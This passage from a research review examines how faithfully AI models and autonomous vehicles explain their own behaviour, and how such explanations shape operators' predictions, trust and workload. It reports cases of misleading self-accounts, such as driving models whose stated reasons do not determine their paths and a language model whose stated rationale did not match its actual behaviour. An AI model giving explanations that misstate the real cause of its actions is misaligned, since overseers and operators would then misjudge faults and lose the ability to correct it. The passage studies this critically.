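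A fair test needs to show how well people predict without the explanation, because many behaviours are easy to guess. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If operators predict the next behaviour correctly 80% of the time without an explanation and 85% with one, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. A gain of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative gain means it misleads operators.

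A false explanation can still predict well in familiar conditions. Suppose a vehicle surfaces whenever its estimated position error exceeds a limit, which usually happens after about two hours. The explanation "It surfaces every two hours" would predict most ascents. In a stronger current, however, the error might reach the limit in 40 minutes, and the early ascent would surprise the operator. A test of predictions should therefore include conditions in which the stated reason and its likely alternatives lead to different behaviour.

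### Thirteen disagreements in 1,331

Fidelity is also a test of prediction, but a surrogate model makes the predictions instead of the operator. In the river trial by Gavriilidis and colleagues, the surrogate disagreed with Neptune about 13 times, each time confusing survey with transit. The table uses an invented split between routine behaviour and replanning to illustrate what the same overall figure of 99% could hide.

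| Illustration | Instances | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine behaviour | 1,318 | 1,318 | 100% |
| Replanning | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,331 | 1,318 | 99% |

Operators rarely ask why a vehicle on a survey line is surveying. If four out of five questions concerned replanning, this surrogate would identify the right behaviour for only one in five.

Even if the surrogate had been correct on all 13 replanning instances, that would be thin evidence. With no errors in n independent cases, the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

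1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no mistakes are found in 13 cases, the error rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 cases without a mistake. The cases would also have to be separate events, because at the recording rate of the simulated missions, 13 consecutive instances could come from one 35-second manoeuvre.

SeeByte could test the surrogate's reasons, as well as its choice of behaviour, by changing the feature given as the cause and checking whether Neptune's behaviour changes.

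### Driving models

Researchers have applied these tests most thoroughly to driving models that write a reason before choosing a path. Manalu and colleagues found that editing the text of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models moved the path much less than blanking the cameras. They also edited the camera images, using software to remove an object that the model had named in its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadows and reflections. They removed 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo 1 and 104 named by AutoVLA, and after each removal had the model write a new reason and choose a new path.

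None of the new reasons cited the missing object as if it were still there, which suggests that the models don't simply invent objects to justify a manoeuvre. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but not how often it occurred.

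Another test used ORION, a driving model whose planner receives a summary signal from the language model instead of the written text. Reversing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect on the path than rewording it. The result is not surprising given that design, but a passenger reading the text would have no way of knowing that the planner does not receive it.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that understand what causes a car's behaviour also plan better paths. They wrote 7,285 questions about real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 36.9%, but the researchers counted unparseable answers as wrong, so some of its failures may be formatting errors.

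Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the planned path was close to zero (−0.1). The researchers conclude that language and planning are decoupled, but 13 models are too few to establish that, since the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The comparison also shows only that the models that answer best don't reliably drive best, not whether a particular model uses its reasons.

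Chembu and colleagues tested this more directly in a smaller experiment in the same paper. For a single scene, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reason with others that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and the path did not change. The much larger set of edits by Manalu and colleagues did move the path a little, which suggests that the text usually has a weak influence on the path rather than none.

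An operator would most want a true reason when the vehicle meets a rare hazard. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* inserted fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Another model, Gemini, then judged whether the text and the path each responded properly to the hazard. Both did in 7.6% of scenes for the paper's own model, which was trained to give more faithful reasons, and in about 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is five scenes against three. The models had also never trained on artificial images, which may have lowered their scores, so the results are a warning rather than an estimate of how the models would behave on a road.

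The same paper notes that a reason can fit both the scene and the path without having produced the path. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change the reason or what it refers to.

### Building the reason into the decision

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by making the stated facts limit which path the vehicle can take. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, started with an existing driving planner that proposes 32 paths and picks one. A separate model extracts facts from the camera images, such as the distance to a red light's stop line or the free road ahead. A fixed rule then deletes any path that conflicts with those facts, and the planner picks from the rest. If the rule deletes every path, the planner's original choice stands.

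When this rule changes the car's path, an engineer can name the fact responsible. The explanation is accurate about the cause even if the fact is wrong, which happened fairly often. The model gave the free distance to within 2 metres in about three-quarters of scenes but missed about a third of red lights in real images.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the facts improved the driving. On a set of difficult scenes, the rule raised the planner's score by 2.4 points on a scale of 100. Some of that gain could have come from changing the path, regardless of the facts, so they compared the rule with a control that changed the path in the same frames without using the facts. The rule scored 2.0 points higher than the control, but the margin of error included zero. With perfectly accurate facts, the advantage was 3.6 points and the margin of error excluded zero. Two learned components that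 received the facts as extra inputs showed no detectable benefit.

The idea would suit an AUV whose planner is a neural network. A rule that deletes any path within 100 metres of a sonar contact would give a true reason for each deletion, short enough to send as a code. It would not explain why the planner rated the deleted path highly, or why it ranked one remaining path above another.

### Language models explaining their own answers

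Researchers have more evidence about models that only produce text. In a common test, still used in 2025, they planted a hint in a question and checked whether a model that followed the hint admitted it. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models follow such hints less often, which gives the test fewer cases to measure. They also note that Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it had no workable dedicated test of faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

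The researchers' own test measures whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers. The model reads a short description, such as one of a patient, answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics.

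Explanations helped for every model. The gain, as defined above, ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have gained only 78%. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

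Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

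In the comparison most useful for vehicles, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Predictions became slightly worse. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. The difference is consistent, but the other models' explanations still provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of it came from a sensible account of the case, regardless of which model wrote it.

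A language model that explains an AUV's log is also an outsider, because different software made the decision. It may do worse than the outsiders in this test. Language models learn from much the same text, so one can make a good guess at why another links chest pain to heart disease, but that text would not teach it when Neptune swaps two survey areas.

### What people learn from the explanations

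The predictors in that study were models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a variation of the question, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?" They then made predictions after also seeing GPT-4's explanation.

Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. On about 700 predictions, that is roughly 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand a model, but in this experiment the explanations increased confidence far more than accuracy. Participants made their predictions without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the change.

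The participants' notes suggest that they did best when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and worse when it contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. For an AUV, an operator can work out what will happen at 150 metres from "because the echo was closer than 100 metres", but not from "to keep the vehicle safe".

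The numbers from these text experiments don't transfer to vehicles. A patient's description has a handful of features and leads to one answer, whereas a vehicle reacts to a stream of readings, and each action changes the readings that follow. The driving results are closer to this case, but they concern models that choose a path several seconds long from camera images. The method does carry over, especially comparing an explanation with no explanation and with an outsider's explanation. No comparable test exists for the explanations of MIRIAM or the Neptune surrogate.

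### Acting well on an unfaithful explanation

An explanation that gives the wrong cause may still lead an operator to do the right thing. If a vehicle rises to report its position but the operator reads that it is rising for a GPS fix, the operator correctly leaves it alone. Mayne and colleagues similarly defend language models' explanations as imperfect but useful for prediction.

This is a good argument when the operator is deciding whether to abort. That decision depends on how often the same explanation appears when something is wrong. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a rising vehicle has a fault, and the interface gives "GPS fix" as the explanation for 95% of harmless ascents. The next table gives the chance of a fault after the operator reads "GPS fix".

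| How often a faulty ascent also gets "GPS fix" | Chance of a fault after reading it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10% |
| 30% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

Assuming that every such fault would lead to a loss, an operator who aborts at any risk of loss above 2% would be justified in continuing only in the case shown in the last row. These figures depend on how the interface responds to faults, not on whether "GPS fix" was the true cause of the harmless ascents. The interface's developers would therefore have to test it on many faults, most of which would have to come from a simulator.

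The same reasoning applies to a boat crew planning when to collect the vehicle. The crew needs a reliable prediction of when it will arrive, and a wrong explanation of why it is late does no harm if the new arrival time is right.

An operator who wants to change what the vehicle is doing needs a true explanation of what would have changed its decision. If the interface attributes a detour to an exclusion zone when the real cause is a low battery, removing the zone will not bring the vehicle back to its survey, and the operator may send it further from home.

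Engineers repairing a vehicle and investigators studying an accident also need the true cause. If an explanation is plausible but wrong, engineers could replace a working sonar and send the vehicle out with the same fault. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

An inaccurate explanation that was harmless in one environment can also become dangerous in another. In open water, "it rises before each survey" may predict a vehicle's behaviour well, even if the vehicle actually rises because its position error has grown too large. A team planning its first dive under an ice shelf needs to know the real reason, and what the vehicle will do when it can't reach the surface.

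## How explanations affect operators' understanding, workload and trust

Even a true explanation helps only if the operator notices it, understands it and gives it the right weight. In two small studies, researchers tested how people responded to MIRIAM, the chat software from the Scottish loch. They did not test whether people could spot a wrong explanation, so the evidence on misplaced trust comes from experiments with other vehicles and software.

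### Chat and situation awareness

Robb and colleagues recruited 16 people who had worked on the SeeTrack map display. They wanted experts because novices might have used the chat just to avoid an unfamiliar map. Each participant watched a recording of a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with the chat running in sync. The experimenter paused the mission at set points and asked eight questions in all, covering Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. One was about the mission's total progress, and another was about whether the battery would last to the recovery point. The researchers counted "don't know" as a wrong answer.

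On average, participants scored 85.2%, or nearly seven out of eight. They said they had used the chat for 6.3 of their answers and SeeTrack, the map display they had helped build, for 3.9, counting answers that drew on both. But their median satisfaction with the MIRIAM chat alone was 3 out of 5.

Participants who used the chat more also scored higher. Part of this could be due to what psychologists call spatial-imagery style, a preference for thinking in diagrams and spatial relations. People with a strong preference of this kind used the chat less (a correlation of −0.56) and also scored lower (−0.51). A partial correlation removes the influence of a third factor:

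r(chat, score, style removed) = (r_cs − r_cp × r_sp) / √[(1 − r_cp²)(1 − r_sp²)]

The correlation between chat use and score was 0.72 after correcting for spatial preference. Working backwards from the published figures gives an uncorrected correlation of about 0.80, so spatial preference explains only a little of the relationship.

With 16 people, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. A bigger problem is that everyone had the chat. Attentive participants might both ask more questions and score better, and would perhaps have scored just as well with the map alone. The study therefore can't show that adding the chat raised anyone's situation awareness. Robb and colleagues nevertheless present it as evidence that chat can improve on graphics alone, and Chiyah Garcia and colleagues later cited it as showing this.

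The score also measures how well people can find information, which is narrower than awareness. In this kind of test, the displays usually go blank during the questions, so people have to answer from memory, but Robb and colleagues describe their participants as extracting information from the interface when asked. Someone who types "What is the total mission progress?" into a chat window and reads out the reply might not have noticed if progress had stopped.

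This version of MIRIAM reported status and faults but did not yet explain behaviour. When one participant asked what a "general electric fault" was, MIRIAM couldn't answer. The researchers added definitions and explanations later, so the 85.2% figure is evidence about status chat and provides very little evidence about explanations of behaviour.

Another participant liked using the chat to confirm what the map showed, and thought it would make operators more assertive in their decisions. But the chat and the map both depend on the vehicle's reports. If the vehicle reports the wrong position, both will give the same wrong position, and comparing them would make the operator more confident without providing any more evidence.

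### How many reasons, and how much detail

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested explanations that varied in soundness (how detailed each reason is) and completeness (how many of the possible reasons the answer includes). They split 21 participants, all of whom worked on AUV software in industry or universities, into three groups of seven. Each group watched three videos in which an operator asks MIRIAM why a vehicle is spiralling down, why it is spiralling up and why it is not going to a target. The videos differed between groups only in MIRIAM's replies.

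| Rating | Several brief reasons | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how AUVs work (of 7) | 5.57 | 5.05 | 4.81 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (of 7) | 6.14 | 5.57 | 5.19 |
| Average of these two | 5.86 | 5.31 | 5.00 |
| Worth reading (of 7) | 6.24 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Trust | 72.0% | 76.7% | 68.4% |

Explanations with several brief reasons scored highest on understanding, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that giving all the reasons is the consistent factor in understanding how a system works, but their comparisons better support keeping the reasons brief. The gap between brief and detailed reasons was significant. The two groups given detailed reasons differed only in the number of reasons, and the gap between them (5.31 against 5.00) was not significant after correction for multiple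 tests. The study had no group given one brief reason, because the researchers thought it would leave out too much to be useful.

The version of MIRIAM that gave a single detailed reason had the lowest ratings, even though its first answer in the published example was the shortest. That answer was 22 words long, compared with 28 for the version with brief reasons and 42 for the one with several detailed reasons. The ratings are more likely explained by readers not needing the detail than by the length of the answers. For instance, the detail included the fact that a GPS fix at the start of a survey improves the data, and these readers had already rated their own understanding of AUVs above 6 out of 7. In a 2013 study of song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, where users needed no special training, detailed and complete explanations worked best, although the study was too small for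 statistical tests.

Participants rated whether an explanation had helped them understand, but nobody tested their understanding, so a wrong explanation that read well could have earned the same ratings as a correct one. It would have been better to stop the video and ask participants what the vehicle would do next.

The researchers also pooled each person's ratings across the three videos. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings and compares the groups' average ranks. The statistic for overall understanding was 17.85. With one rating per person and no ties, three groups of seven can produce at most 17.82, and only if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the next. These groups overlapped a good deal, so the test must have treated repeated ratings from the same person as if they came from different people.

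That exaggerates the evidence, because a generous rater tends to be generous every time. If m ratings from the same person correlate at ρ, then N ratings are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Each group gave 21 overall ratings, three per person. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about 10 or 11, and the gap of 0.55 between brief and detailed reasons would be only slightly larger than its standard error. The advantage of brief reasons is plausible but could be chance.

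The trust result is even weaker. Each person gave one trust score at the end, and with seven people in a group, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. The largest difference, between the group given several detailed reasons and the group given one, was about half that. It was not significant, but the study was too small to tell whether trust really differed between the groups.

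In the second video, MIRIAM's most likely reason changes, and the group that saw one reason at a time reacted worst to the change. But by the third video, that group gave the highest rating for understanding how AUVs work. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that a single reason might suit less urgent situations, where operators can build knowledge over time.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

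Larger experiments have studied transparency, meaning how much of a system's goals, reasoning and expectations its display shows. The best known, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), had participants direct several uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

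*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the rates for the two fuller displays. Subtracting the reported gains from those rates gives the rates for the basic display.

| What the agent displayed | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plan only | About 76% | About 55% |
| The plan and its reasons | 87% | 67% |
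| The plan, its reasons and what was uncertain | 89% | 81% |

Showing reasons reduced both under-trust and over-trust. Participants who saw only the plan rejected about a quarter of the good advice (under-trust) and followed nearly half of the bad advice (over-trust). With reasons, participants still followed a third of the bad advice. When the uncertainty was also shown, they followed a fifth of it. Response time and workload did not increase.

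The uncertainty information identified specific unknowns for the agent, such as how fog would affect speed. MIRIAM's "medium confidence" signals a need for care without identifying the source of the uncertainty. "Medium confidence, because there has been no depth report for three minutes" would take little more space and suggest what to wait for.

An AUV operator's position differs from that of these participants in at least two ways. The participants had information that should have led them to overrule the agent, whereas the vehicle normally has more information than the operator about the water around it. The agent was also wrong unusually often. Accepting every plan would have been right in 62.5% of missions, and participants with the fullest display were right in about 86%. If the agent were wrong only once in twenty missions, accepting every plan would be right 95% of the time, while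 the acceptance rates in the last row would give only 89%. People would probably accept more of a better agent's advice, but they would then be likely to accept more of its mistakes too.

### When more information hurts

Bhaskara's review covers five studies. Performance generally improved when the agent gave its reasons, but further information sometimes made it worse.

In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also gave the time of the report behind that reason, most of the benefit disappeared. The researchers thought the extra information had created ambiguity.

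AUV interfaces still need to show the age of a report, but an operator who sees only a time has to work out what it implies. For a vehicle surveying at 2.5 knots, the interface could instead display "Position six minutes old, vehicle may have moved 460 metres".

The findings on uncertainty also conflict. Selkowitz and colleagues paused a simulation to question participants about a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Showing the robot's predicted outcomes improved participants' comprehension and projection, but the improvement was no longer clear when the display also showed uncertainty. The conflict may be due to how the displays presented uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues used a sentence as well as symbols, while Selkowitz and colleagues used semi-transparent blocks and icons, which take more effort to interpret.

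### A tendency to agree

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use the extra information to check advice or just to feel better about following it. The participants were students who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. Software recommended one and was right 80% of the time. The fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle, so a careful reader could find its mistakes, such as a weather effect it had left out.

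In the first experiment, with 73 students, the fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92%. It did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice, and the average was slightly lower. The researchers separated two possible causes using signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, F is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good advice from bad. A more negative c means they are more inclined to agree, whatever the advice. The fuller display left d′ about the same but moved c from −0.30 to −0.48.

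The next table uses invented acceptance rates to show why this matters. Both operators are equally good at telling good advice from bad (d′ is about 1.76), but one is more inclined to accept recommendations. Each receives 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. Following bad advice costs fifty times as much as rejecting good advice, the same ratio as in the earlier example of a lost vehicle and a lost survey.

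| | Less inclined to agree | More inclined to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 88% | 92% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 36% |
| Decisions that were right | 84.8 | 86.4 |
| Total cost of mistakes | 290 | 366 |

The operator who agrees more often makes more correct decisions but costs a quarter more. Comparing the displays only on overall accuracy would therefore lead evaluators to choose the wrong one.

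When Tatasciore and colleagues combined their results with those of their earlier studies of the same task, fuller displays did improve accuracy. They also reduced decision time and workload, and increased trust. The researchers suspect that mixing the two displays at random in the first experiment kept participants from developing a routine for reading the fuller one.

### Leaving the operator to ask

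Tatasciore and colleagues also tested explanations on request, as in MIRIAM, by letting participants choose the fuller display for each mission. They expected people who asked for information to read it more carefully.

Participants asked for it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in a second, with 88 students. Twelve of the 73 participants in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never asked. Participants asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but only slightly more often when it was labelled high-risk (40% against 37%), even though a mistake on those missions cost them more of their bonus.

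Letting participants choose the display did not make their decisions more accurate than either fixed display did, and in the first experiment they reported a higher workload. The fuller display had little effect on accuracy in these experiments, so they were a poor test of whether choosing it helps. Forcing people to read everything may be worse than letting them choose. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants who requested information as they needed it decided faster, with similar accuracy, and trusted the system more than participants who had to step through all of it.

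For an AUV, the concern is that an operator may see a familiar-looking climb and not ask the reason for it. If the reason would show whether a manoeuvre is routine or caused by a fault, the interface should display it without being asked, even if it gives all other explanations only on request.

### Workload

Researchers usually measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Transparency often doesn't raise workload on this measure. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies in which transparency had benefits without increasing workload. In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on ships that avoid collisions autonomously, Koen van de Merwe found effects on situation awareness and task performance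 but none on mental workload. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes one of the experiments on such ships, in which 34 professional navigators interpreted the information the system gave them.

The wider evidence on workload is more mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which workload rose, mainly on the scale for physical demand. The researchers thought participants might have been reporting the effort of reading more text. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked at the display longer when it contained more information. Other studies found no change in workload or a reduction. van de Merwe (2023) quotes a conclusion that limits the favorable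 findings to people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it.

Neither MIRIAM study measured workload, but we can estimate reading time. At four words a second, the detailed 42-word answer takes about ten seconds to read and the brief 28-word answer takes seven. Reading an explanation for each of the 144 changes in the earlier three-vehicle example would take about 25 minutes with detailed answers and 17 with brief ones. That is manageable over a shift, but if all three vehicles change plan in the same minute, the operator needs about half a minute just to read the detailed answers, which leaves less time to decide which vehicle needs attention.

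### Spoken advice and confirmed mistakes

Robb and colleagues had no comparison without chat, so *Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2020) is useful even though its experiment did not involve AUVs. Bogg and colleagues gave 24 participants a computer task with a software teammate and tested the effect of letting it talk. Synthetic speech improved performance and made the participants feel more like part of a team.

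When the software gave spoken advice, though, participants consistently followed it, even when this meant changing their behaviour and taking more risks. This isn't necessarily over-trust, since a risk can be worth taking and performance did improve. But they would follow wrong advice just as readily. Later versions of MIRIAM can speak, so their developers would need to test spoken explanations that include some deliberate errors.

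People also let mistakes through when prompted to check the software's output. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface* (Zaroukian, Bakdash and colleagues, 2017), participants reported in their own words what they saw in a simulated surveillance task. A conversational agent restated each report in a controlled language, and the participant could accept or reject the restatement. The agent was right 92% of the time, and some participants accepted incorrect restatements. The researchers attribute this to complacency, since the agent was usually right.

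A confirmation step is the obvious safeguard for a chat interface that lets operators command a vehicle, but this result suggests that it lets some errors through. If an operator gives 50 orders, the software misreads four of them (8%), and the operator catches three of those errors, one wrong order still reaches the vehicle. Drawing the new track on the map before the operator confirms it would probably work better than adding another sentence to approve, because a track to the wrong area is easier to notice than a wrong word.

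An answer should name the vehicle it describes, in case the system misread the question. If an operator asks about vehicle1's battery and the reply is "62 percent", the operator can't tell whether the figure is actually for vehicle0. A full reply, such as "The battery level of vehicle1 is 62 percent", identifies the vehicle, so the operator would notice a mix-up without an extra step.

Language models may make such errors harder to notice. MIRIAM's "don't know" replies were visible failures, whereas a language model can give a well-formed answer to a question it has misread. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. It is not known whether experienced AUV operators would be as easily reassured.

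### Fitting the answer to the reader and the moment

Most of the people in the two MIRIAM studies develop AUV software. They know which conditions trigger a GPS fix, so they can fill in what a brief reason leaves out. An operator in their first season at sea may not be able to, and could find the clause about improving the data the most useful part. The result for song recommendations is consistent with this. Researchers would need to give the same explanations to developers and new operators to find out. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* describes simulator tests of this kind for ships, with both nautical students and licensed navigators.

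Robb and colleagues found that users were more satisfied when MIRIAM's replies were longer, which seems to contradict the preference for brief reasons. But the evidence for this is very weak, because their statistical model included at least five measures for only 16 people. It explained 36% of the variation in satisfaction, and five measures unrelated to satisfaction would explain about a third by chance in a sample that small.

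People in the same job also differ in what they prefer and where they look. The spatial thinkers in the SeeTrack study preferred the map, and *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) reports different gaze patterns among people watching two robots on one screen. An operator who watches the map may not read a reason that appears only in the chat, so the interface could also show a short label beside the vehicle's dot.

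According to Tatasciore and colleagues, earlier studies found that transparency does not make up for the harm done by high time pressure or competing tasks. Bhaskara reports a suggestion, untested at the time, that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. For a climbing vehicle, that would be "Surfacing for GPS fix, should resume transit by 14:31." The operator can act on this without knowing the reason for the fix, and if the vehicle is still on the surface at 14:40, the operator can tell from the missed time that something may be wrong.

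Putting these findings together gives a starting point for design, although no study has compared all these users.

| Reader | Show first | Leave for a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operator, one vehicle | Every plausible reason, briefly, and what is uncertain | Why the manoeuvre is normal |
| New operator | The same, with a clause on why the manoeuvre is normal | The rule that triggers it |
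| Operator of several vehicles | The vehicle that may have a fault, and what it should do next | Reasons for routine changes |
| Engineer after recovery | The recorded reason and the readings behind it | Nothing that the log can supply |

The interface should limit how many plausible reasons it gives for the vehicle's behaviour. An operator can easily compare two or three, but can't weigh ten during a mission. The interface could group the harmless reasons ("GPS fix or move to transit depth") and list any possible fault separately, even if the fault is less likely.

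A convincing test of such an interface would use real operators and measure their decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that they needed 73 people to detect the effect they expected, and few organisations have that many AUV operators. Researchers could instead show each operator dozens of short recorded episodes, some with explanations and some without, and ask whether to continue or abort. Some vehicles would have to be faulty and some explanations wrong. The researchers could then count needless aborts and missed faults separately, and analyse the results by operator to avoid treating one person's repeated answers as if they came from different people.
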